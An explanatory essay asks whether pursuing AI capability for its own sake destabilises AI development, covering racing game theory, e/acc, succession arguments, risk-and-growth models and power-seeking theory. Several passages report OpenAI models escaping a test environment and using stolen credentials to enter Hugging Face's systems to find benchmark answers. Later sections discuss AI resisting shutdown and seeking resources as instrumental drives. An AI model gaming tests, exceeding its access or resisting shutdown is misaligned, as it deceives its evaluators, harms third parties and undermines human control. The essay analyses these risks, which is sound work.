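# Does pursuing AI capability for its own sake destabilise AI development? The arguments, the evidence from racing, and the governance responses

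## What does pursuing AI capability for its own sake mean?

An AI system's capability is what it can do, regardless of what people use it for or whether it behaves as they intend. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time, released or not. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to advance it. People who build such systems usually name a purpose for them, such as curing disease or defending a country, but some treat greater capability as a goal in itself, or as reason enough to act. People disagree, including within these companies, about whether this makes AI development less stable.

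In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, which their own employers were driving. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and none of them claimed to want speed for its own sake. Competitive pressure is a plausible explanation, but a company that wanted capability for another reason could offer the same one, so it helps to separate what people do about capability from why they do it.

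### Four attitudes to capability

A person values capability as a final end if they would want more of it even when it brought no further benefit to anyone. Few people say this openly. The closest statement comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favours the fastest possible technological growth. An early e/acc text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that intelligence is one such arrangement, and that people ought to help the process along. The movement professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so its followers can count a civilisation of machine minds as progress. But e/acc fits the definition only loosely, because the notes also praise consciousness and the growth of civilisation, which are broader than the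 ability to perform tasks.

People can also chase a measured target that began as a stand-in for something else. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it helps them understand, but a company can announce "AI solves famous problem" even if nobody understands more afterwards. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, reports that some mathematicians worry that publicity about such milestones distorts the purpose of their subject. AI systems can make the same substitution more crudely. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark (a standard test) that OpenAI was using to evaluate them. A score obtained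 that way would have misled OpenAI about the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

Someone can treat capability as a reason to act without valuing it, simply because they or a rival could get more of it. In a much-quoted 2024 passage, reproduced in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), the argument works only if superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states know this. Under those conditions, a gap in capability becomes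 a reason to build a system before anyone has decided what it is for.

The fourth attitude is the ordinary one, which values capability as a means to a stated benefit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, advocates this attitude. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. It also argues that companies must slow the growth of capability so that work on preventing harm can catch up. These positions are consistent because capability is only the means. When getting more of it sooner puts the benefit at risk, a person with this attitude has a reason to accept less, unlike a person who values capability as a final end.

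That difference is hard to observe from outside, because profit, prestige and national rivalry can produce the same conduct as a love of capability for itself. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he called necessary to win the race to AGI. A shareholder, an e/acc enthusiast and an official worried about China would all want those hours. Money alone would explain a great deal. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

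The motive for pursuing AI capability often does not matter, because capability could outgrow the means of controlling it whatever the developers intended. Motive matters more when choosing a remedy. A company racing for profit may willingly slow down under a rule that also binds its competitors, but someone who thinks the growth of intelligence is good in itself would regard the rule itself as harmful.

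### Three kinds of stability

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives "stable" a precise meaning. A set of choices is stable, or an equilibrium, if no party would gain by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about sitting together. If both go to the same shop, whichever it is, neither has a reason to leave alone. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. One friend may be stuck in the shop they like less, and in one situation the paper models, two well-matched states both race to superintelligence and neither can gain by stopping alone, though both know that the likely end is ruin.

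Stability here means that rival developers hold back and none of them would gain by breaking away. Racing is the opposite, in which each developer builds capability as fast as possible because its rivals are doing so or might.

Stability between humans and AI means that both sides keep to an arrangement as their powers change. Suppose an AI system does useful work and accepts correction, while its operators promise limits on how they will alter or delete it. This arrangement may last only because the operators can switch the system off, and it may fail if the system becomes capable enough to stop them. The bargain matters less the better aligned the system is, meaning the more it pursues what its developers and users intend. Operators would not need to bargain with a fully aligned system. However, misalignment can stay hidden until a system has more autonomy or capability, which is also when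 a bargain would be hardest to enforce.

Stability between capability and control means that safety work advances fast enough for people to keep understanding, testing, correcting and containing AI systems as they become more capable. The chief threat to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Each cycle could be faster than the last, while the people checking the results work at much the same speed. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Writing code is only part of research, so this does not show that AI can complete the cycle on its own, but Amodei holds that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors. He proposes pacing, which means holding capability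 growth to a rate that safety work can match. A pause would go further and stop some or all development for a time.

One of these kinds of stability can hold while another fails. If OpenAI and all its rivals had agreed to stop training new models the day before the Hugging Face break-in, and had all kept their word, the break-in could still have happened, because the models that carried it out already existed. Conversely, control can hold while relations between rivals collapse. Katzke and Futerman argue that even if a state had complete technical control of its superintelligence project, nuclear-armed rivals would still see the project as a mortal threat and might attack its data centres before it could finish. A company could also keep its AI systems under firm control while breaking every promise it had made to them.

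### The prisoner's dilemma

Most accounts of why no company or country will slow down alone rest on the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

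Abraham and colleagues apply the model to two countries developing AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Suppose, for illustration, that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of being first, so its expected payoff is 6. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to three in four, which raises its expected payoff to 8 and lowers the other's to 4. Acceleration by either country also makes an accident or misuse more likely, which lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 1. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

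| | B keeps to baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If B accelerates, A gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. A therefore does better by accelerating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium, and it gives each country 5, although both would get 6 if they held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

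The table describes a single choice, but real rivals choose repeatedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game's inventors persuaded colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. In repeated play, a player can punish a betrayal in the next round, and if nobody knows which round will be the last, that threat can keep patient players cooperating. If players know which round is last, the threat fails, at least among perfectly rational players. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both betray then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. AGI complicates this, as Abraham and colleagues point out, because its arrival ends the game and might come in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime.

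The table also treats the two countries as equals, which real competitors seldom are. A leader might instead have a 90% chance of winning at equal speeds, in a contest where the winner takes everything and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. On one setting of the formulas in Roussel and colleagues, this leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard still does best to race, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to about a third.

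The most disputed omission is shared disaster. In the usual story of the two suspects, no outcome ruins both of them whichever one talks. The table does include a harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, but it is small. If that harm rises from 1 to 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would have had by holding back. If the other country accelerates, joining in is still better, giving it 3 rather than 1. There are then two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In general, the dilemma holds only while the expected gain from accelerating alone (2 in this example), before subtracting the shared harm, exceeds that harm.

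*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result using the probability that the winner loses control of its system. If winning is worth W and a disaster would mean a loss of D, then building against a rival who holds back is a bad bet once that probability exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. The formula is sound given its assumptions, but W and D are judgements, and people with power may judge them oddly. One commenter observed that superintelligence built quickly could allow an individual to live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age, and someone who believes that would put a very high value on W.

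The table's payoffs therefore reflect the players' attitudes to capability. Anyone who would welcome machine intelligence in place of human control might count what others call the disaster as a gain. If the shared cost of 1 becomes a benefit of 1, mutual acceleration gives each side 7, compared with 6 for mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues consider this case and call it implausible, which is surely true for governments. A player with those values would face no dilemma, and assurance about the rival's intentions would give it no reason to slow down.

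## Why do some hold that capability growth is good or harmless?

Some people would welcome machine intelligence in place of human control, so they fear a race less than most do. Many more favour fast growth in capability because they expect AI to save lives, think delay is the greater danger, or doubt that capability alone changes much. These views support different claims. Someone can think growth is good for its results and still consider it dangerous, or think it harmless and expect little benefit from it. Someone can also accept that growth is dangerous but oppose slowing it, if slowing it would do more harm than good.

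### Intelligence as an end in itself

The thermodynamic argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis about matter far from equilibrium that the notes credit to Jeremy England. In a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founders of e/acc also made a case that does not rely on physics. They said that they wanted to advance civilisation and that competition and capitalism drive it forward. They chose their name to tease effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

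Critics object that the thermodynamic argument commits the naturalistic fallacy by inferring that something is good because nature does it. According to a contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This replaces the claim that growth is good with the claim that it is inevitable, and if it were inevitable, nobody would need to promote it. It is also unclear whether the physics favours speed, because a civilisation that grows cautiously and lasts a million years would use far more energy than one that grows quickly and destroys itself within a century.

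A better defence does not rely on physics. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* points out that Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of e/acc, does not consider human extinction acceptable, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. On this reading, supporters and critics mainly disagree about whether markets will make AI systems behave well. Markets reward systems that do what their buyers want, but they give much less protection to people outside the sale, whom a catastrophe would mostly harm. Many supporters may not hold the grander view. One contributor to *What is up with e/acc* says that most simply like new technology and regard slowing AI as they would regard banning penicillin, though another replies that many openly see AI as humanity's successor.

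Richard Sutton has made the best-known case for succession. Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the argument as four predictions, namely that the world will not reach a consensus on how to proceed, that researchers will eventually create true intelligence, that AI will then surpass present human intelligence, and that power will flow to the most intelligent agents. Succession could still be terrible even if all four are true, so Sutton also needs a premise about value. *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, one that people should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What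 is the future of AI alignment?* summarises another talk, in which Sutton also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

However, a successor might not be worth having. Sutton's predictions would still come true if an AI system displaced humanity while pursuing something trivial or having no conscious experience. Some people who take succession seriously accept this. In the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, for example, Faggella introduces a series on how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Anyone who sets such a standard has a reason to slow down, because they need time to check whether a system meets it and the power to refuse one that fails.

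Sutton would probably answer that the power to refuse is either an illusion or a danger. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes Sutton's preferred alternative, decentralised cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. This is a fair warning about giving one authority control over all AI, but it is a much weaker case for speed, because cooperation between parties with different goals usually depends on each being able to withdraw or retaliate, and people might lose that ability quickly. Sutton does not seem to have a quick transition in mind. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that Sutton calls the outcome an "unalloyed good" but expects such agents to take several decades to create. People who could accept a succession over that period might reasonably object to one that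 took two years.

### Growth valued for its effects

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep supplying it. The manifesto considers AI the most important technology because it can help to solve almost any other problem. It concludes that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and it likens those deaths to murder. It also lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas it opposes.

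That step counts the people who would die because AI came late but not those who might die because it came too soon. Andreessen answers in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and code with no motives of its own, so it is a mistake to imagine it deciding to kill people. But AI systems can do harm without motives like those of living things. The aim of doing well on a test was enough to lead OpenAI models to break into Hugging Face.

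Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about existential risk, describes the harm of delay more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, namely the ordinary ageing and disease that will otherwise kill nearly everyone now alive. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence would give them 1,000 years if it went well and kill them at once if it did not. Developing it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 96%.

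In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this kind of argument "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was responding to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says in the forum version that the effect on existential risk from an impersonal standpoint would also matter to an overall judgement. Future generations would have much more to lose from extinction than from a short delay.

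Even for people now alive, the argument supports haste less strongly than it may seem to. The 96% figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, but most proposals to slow down concern a delay of a year or two. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If safe superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived, a year's delay would lower each person's chance of benefiting by about 0.75 percentage points on average. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Given this trade-off, Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

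The economist Tyler Cowen values growth for its effects over generations. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that societies should aim for the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain while respecting human rights. Small differences in growth rates compound, so after a century an economy growing at 3% a year is about 19 times its original size, while one growing at 2% is only about seven times. Cowen also argues that people should give the distant future almost as much weight as the present, which makes the extra wealth count for more.

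The same weight on the future makes extinction count for more. Someone who cares about the next thousand years should give up a little growth now to avoid a small chance of losing all future growth. Cowen can reply that the sacrifice may be unnecessary because growth reduces the danger. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, recommends an essay in which Aschenbrenner argues this. He says that people value their lives more as they get richer and become willing to spend more on safety, so faster growth makes this happen sooner.

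### When speed shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They start from the fact that the world is already dangerous. Because nuclear weapons exist, a society that froze its technology today would still risk nuclear war every year, until one eventually happened. The paper revises an economic model that Aschenbrenner, who later warned about being left behind on AGI, first set out in 2019.

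Their argument depends on a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom. State risk is danger that lasts as long as a hazardous condition does, like the danger of an asteroid strike for a planet that can't deflect one. Transition risk comes from the step to a new level of technology, such as the first run of an experiment that nobody fully understands. Moving faster shortens the time people spend in a hazardous condition, but they still have to take the same steps.

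For state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, as:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard rate. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard rate if x stays the same. Because β is larger than α, people can more than offset this by spending the gains on safety. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while people consume the same amount as before, x halves and so does the hazard rate.

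Whether people would make that choice depends on how they value consumption. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If this effect is strong enough, a sensible government gives up little consumption for safety at first and much more later, so the hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the 2024 paper's main simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

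Faster progress can reduce the risk of catastrophe by shortening a dangerous period. Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous range of technology that takes 50 years at the normal pace, with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. At double the pace and the same hazard rate, the passage takes 25 years and the probability falls to about 22%.

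Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for transition risk allows the hazard rate to rise with speed. It multiplies the hazard rate by the speed of technological growth raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles it, and if ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples it. The table gives the probability of catastrophe over the whole passage.

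| Pace | Years in danger | ζ = 0 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| Normal | 50 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Double | 25 | 22% | 39% | 63% |

When ζ is 1, each step carries the same danger at any speed, so the pace makes no difference. When ζ is above 1, moving faster makes each step more dangerous, which could happen if developers had less time to learn from one system before building the next.

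Both kinds of risk can be present at once. Suppose that, at the normal pace, state risk contributes 0.4 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk, with ζ = 2, contributes 0.1. Doubling the pace halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Doubling it again brings the total back to 0.5. The safest pace is therefore twice the normal one. If transition risk contributed 0.4 and state risk 0.1, the safest pace would be half the normal one. The December 2025 paper likewise argues, in a passage that the business newsletter 2PM reproduces in *Strategy* (2026), that going faster may stop reducing the danger beyond some pace, but that the safest growth rate is above zero whenever any state risk exists. 2PM concludes that people should accelerate. That does not follow, because developers may already be going faster than the safest rate.

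Good policy can make acceleration safer. In the 2024 model, once people have started paying for safety, acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If β and γ are both 2, the threshold is 3 instead of 1. This is partly because one precaution can cover several risks. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so running the experiments at the same time saves money. But every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the saving in such cases.

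### Does the argument apply to AI?

In an early objection, described in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that Aschenbrenner's original model tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now make the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and consider the model robust to this criticism. Thorstad's other doubts remain, namely that spending more on safety might not improve it much and that governments might not spend what they should.

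The most serious problem with applying the main result to AI is its assumption that people speed up everything together, including the technologies and institutions that keep them safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances, so that the hazard rate after t years is A/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. An AI company that speeds up capability while lawmakers and safety researchers continue at their old pace is closer to this example than to the main model.

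Defenders of speed can argue that capable AI also speeds up safety research. Amodei makes this point, though in support of pacing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the risk depends on whether that research works. It models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches the period to 30 months by limiting capability research raises the chance of losing control by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. If safety research works as well as the forecasters suppose, a 12-month pause at the start,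 with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the chance to 15%.

Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on when it happens. In Gan's basic model, another month of pausing is worthwhile when the protection it adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of waiting. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, this holds until about month 16. After that, the systems already in use are so dangerous, and so little development remains, that continuing is safer. So even someone who accepts the argument from state risk can favour slowing down early and oppose it later. Gan's results depend heavily on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

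Waiting can also help by revealing which dangers are real. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, and that cannot undo an expansion. The company may also gain more than society if the technology turns out well, or lose less if it turns out badly. The regulator secures the best guaranteed result for society, however the company learns, by capping how far the technology may have expanded by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Good news can loosen the cap, so this is not a case for stopping development.

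The argument that wealth leads to safety also assumes that people will still be in charge when they are rich enough to want safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by transformative AI instead. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk of extinction, the precautions that a richer humanity would have chosen may never be taken. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to help partly because it brings strict regulation of risky technology sooner. They add that if Andreessen is read as opposing significant sacrifices for safety, their paper does not support that view.

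### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that greater capability leads quickly to either the benefits or the disasters that others predict. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on what people connect a system to and what they allow it to do. They therefore disagree with Sutton, who expects the most intelligent agents to gain power.

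*AI as Normal Technology* also separates the stages by which technology spreads. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a language model for lawyers. Building a better model is invention, making a legal research tool from it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Companies can invent quickly, but diffusion requires firms to retrain staff, change their procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Similarly, factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan stresses in slides of the same title that a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

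Narayanan and Kapoor take the risks of AI accidents, misuse and damage to institutions seriously, and they want governments to make society more resilient. They think people can keep control with familiar methods such as monitoring AI systems and giving each one only the access it needs. They oppose measures that assume superintelligence is near, such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, arguing that these concentrate power and make society more fragile.

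Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) warns against treating each new model as settling the debate. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, some of them became more sympathetic to the pair's earlier essay on AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product release could change their minds. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated whether AI is normal as a fundamental question. A later rebuttal, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay has stayed popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

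In 2026, Claude came to write most of Anthropic's internal code. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow diffusion protects people is weaker when the inventor is also the user, because a company can put a new model to work on AI research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. They could still reply that recursive self-improvement inside a company would speed up invention but leave diffusion much as it was, since better models must go through the same slow process before they transform anything else.

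The Hugging Face break-in challenges the distinction between capability and power. No customer had adopted the models that carried it out, yet they were capable enough to gain access that nobody had given them. Defenders of the normal-technology view can point out that the models used stolen credentials, as human criminals do, and that better security could have stopped them. That reply is reasonable as long as the people defending computer systems improve as fast as the AI attacking them. If they don't, limits on an AI system's access will hold only until it is capable enough to get around them.

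Social obstacles could still slow the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that unhindered progress towards a technological singularity, a point of runaway AI advance, is highly unlikely because technology develops within a society. But the paper also discusses scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy and government as AI systems outperform them in one field after another. Slow diffusion would give people more time to notice and resist such a change, but would not ensure that they did, particularly if each step saved money or improved a service.

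## What follows if greater capability counts as a reason to act?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still ask whether greater capability is in itself a good reason to act. Critics object that this principle would also entitle AI to override the people who rely on it, that a goal of ever more capability conflicts with every limit, and that people who pursue a measure of success can lose sight of what it measured. Some of these objections concern what people want and others concern what AI systems might pursue, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the other.

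### Would a more capable AI have the same entitlement?

In 2008 someone asked AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, whether humans have a greater right to live than other animals and, if so, whether much more intelligent beings would have a greater right to live than humans. The reciprocity argument raises this challenge for anyone who thinks that being more capable entitles humans to override others.

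1. If greater capability entitles humans to override less capable beings, it also entitles anything more capable than humans to override humans.
2. AI systems may become more capable than humans.
3. Therefore, anyone who claims this entitlement for humans must accept that AI systems could come to hold it over them.

The argument is that anyone who accepts the principle must also accept that AI would have such an entitlement, not that AI would actually have one. Most people would rather give up the principle, but someone who welcomes AI as humanity's successor could accept the conclusion.

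One reply is that moral status, meaning how much a being's interests count for their own sake, does not depend on capability. Haslanger (2008), writing on AskPhilosophers, argues that being alive is not enough to make a life valuable, since weeding a garden is not wrong, but that sentience, the capacity to feel, might be. If so, a being would not gain a stronger moral claim by being cleverer. Ball and Sachs (2019) object to inferring directly from humans' intellectual superiority that they may kill animals or destroy their habitat. They consider this an example of the naturalistic fallacy, which critics also find in e/acc's thermodynamic argument.

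These are good reasons to reject the entitlement, but they apply to humans too. Someone who gives this reply to a superintelligent AI can't also claim that human capability justifies overriding animals, other people or less capable AI systems.

Some philosophers connect moral status with mental capacities. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes hierarchical accounts, such as Shelly Kagan's, on which beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities may have higher moral value. It also reports the worry that an AI with superhuman status could have a legitimate claim to scarce resources at humanity's expense. But these capacities differ from capability at tasks. A chess program gains no moral status by beating every human player. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) gives an example of a mental capacity when it imagines an AI that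 could feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human.

That paper also considers whether moral status might have a final threshold, which humans have already crossed. Superhuman AI would then have the same moral status as humans, however far it exceeded them in other ways. This would let someone rank humans above animals without ranking AI above humans, but they would have to explain why extra capacity matters so much below the threshold and not at all above it. The philosopher Michael Huemer made a similar argument against the economist Bryan Caplan in a post on Econlib (2016). Huemer argued that Caplan can treat the pain of billions of farm animals as unimportant only if the badness of pain rises about a millionfold somewhere between a cow's intelligence and a typical human's, then levels off almost at once.

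*Artificial Persons* (2026) suggests a less arbitrary place for the line. It holds that the status of AI systems depends first on whether they are persons, which it judges by faculties such as being reasonable and rational. If personhood depends on the ability to understand reasons and answer for one's conduct, doing so faster need not make anyone more of a person. This protects humans from a claim of superiority, but it also makes any AI that meets the standard their peer. *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers a compromise in which a superhuman entity counts as one person for some purposes and gets more weight for others.

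The argument can also be made as a prediction that, because humans have exploited less intelligent animals, a superintelligent AI will exploit humans. This prediction doesn't follow from the argument about consistency, because an AI system's behaviour depends on its training, not on what humans deserve. Human precedent might have some influence, since language models learn from human writing, but that writing includes objections to cruelty as well as excuses for it, and developers then train the models further.

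Human treatment of animals is also a mixed precedent. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), which uses animal ethics to ask how a sentient superintelligence might regard people, describes how moral concern has spread from mammals to other vertebrates and to animals such as octopuses. Animals still have much weaker legal protection than humans. An AI that copied this pattern might protect people while still ranking them below itself. An AI might also override people without believing it was entitled to, simply because they were in the way of another goal.

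### A goal with no stopping point

The argument from limits is simpler.

1. Someone who wants more capability for its own sake would prefer a higher level to any level they have reached.
2. Every limit on capability rules out some higher level.
3. Therefore, every limit conflicts with what that person wants.

A person whose values conflict with a limit on capability may still comply with it. They may have other values that matter more to them, or may accept a temporary limit because a catastrophe would end all further growth. Their choice also depends on how quickly the value of extra capability falls off. Suppose that a level c is worth c/(1 + c), so more is always better but each gain is smaller than the last. Moving from level 99 to level 199 raises the worth from 0.99 to 0.995. If the move carried a 1% chance of losing everything, its expected worth would be about 0.985, so the person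 would stay where they were. If a level of c were simply worth c, the same gamble would be worth about 197, compared with 99 for staying, and they would take it. The argument therefore shows that a permanent cap will always deprive such a person of something they value, but not that they will be reckless.

AI systems can pose this problem even if they don't value capability for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that unless it was designed with special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win at chess. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalised this as instrumental convergence. Some means, including survival, resources and better thinking, help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

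A modest final goal may not remove the incentive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it could keep using resources to recount them. But this assumes that the AI values every tiny gain in the probability of success. An AI that stopped once it was 99% sure would have no reason to keep counting, though it might still use drastic means to reach 99%.

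Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave part of this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, which is a model with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The paper defines the power of a state s as:

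POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards an agent starting there could obtain. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the first factor rescales the total to roughly a reward per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well under many different goals.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to one final state, in which it is off for good. Going right leads to a junction, where it can choose between two other final states. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the off state is 1/2 and the power of the junction is 2/3. With nine final states to choose from, the junction's power would be 9/10.

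A patient agent should go left only if being off has the highest reward of the three final states. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to those states, and going right is best in four of them. The theorem extends this to larger environments in which one branch contains a copy of the other's options plus others. For any reward function, at least half of the variants produced by shuffling its rewards among the states favour the branch with more options.

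That result assumes that the environment has the right symmetry and that the agent acts optimally, and "most goals" means most ways of shuffling the rewards. Developers don't shuffle rewards at random. In the example, switching off is the best choice in a third of the assignments, and a developer who wants an AI to accept shutdown will try to train it towards one of those.

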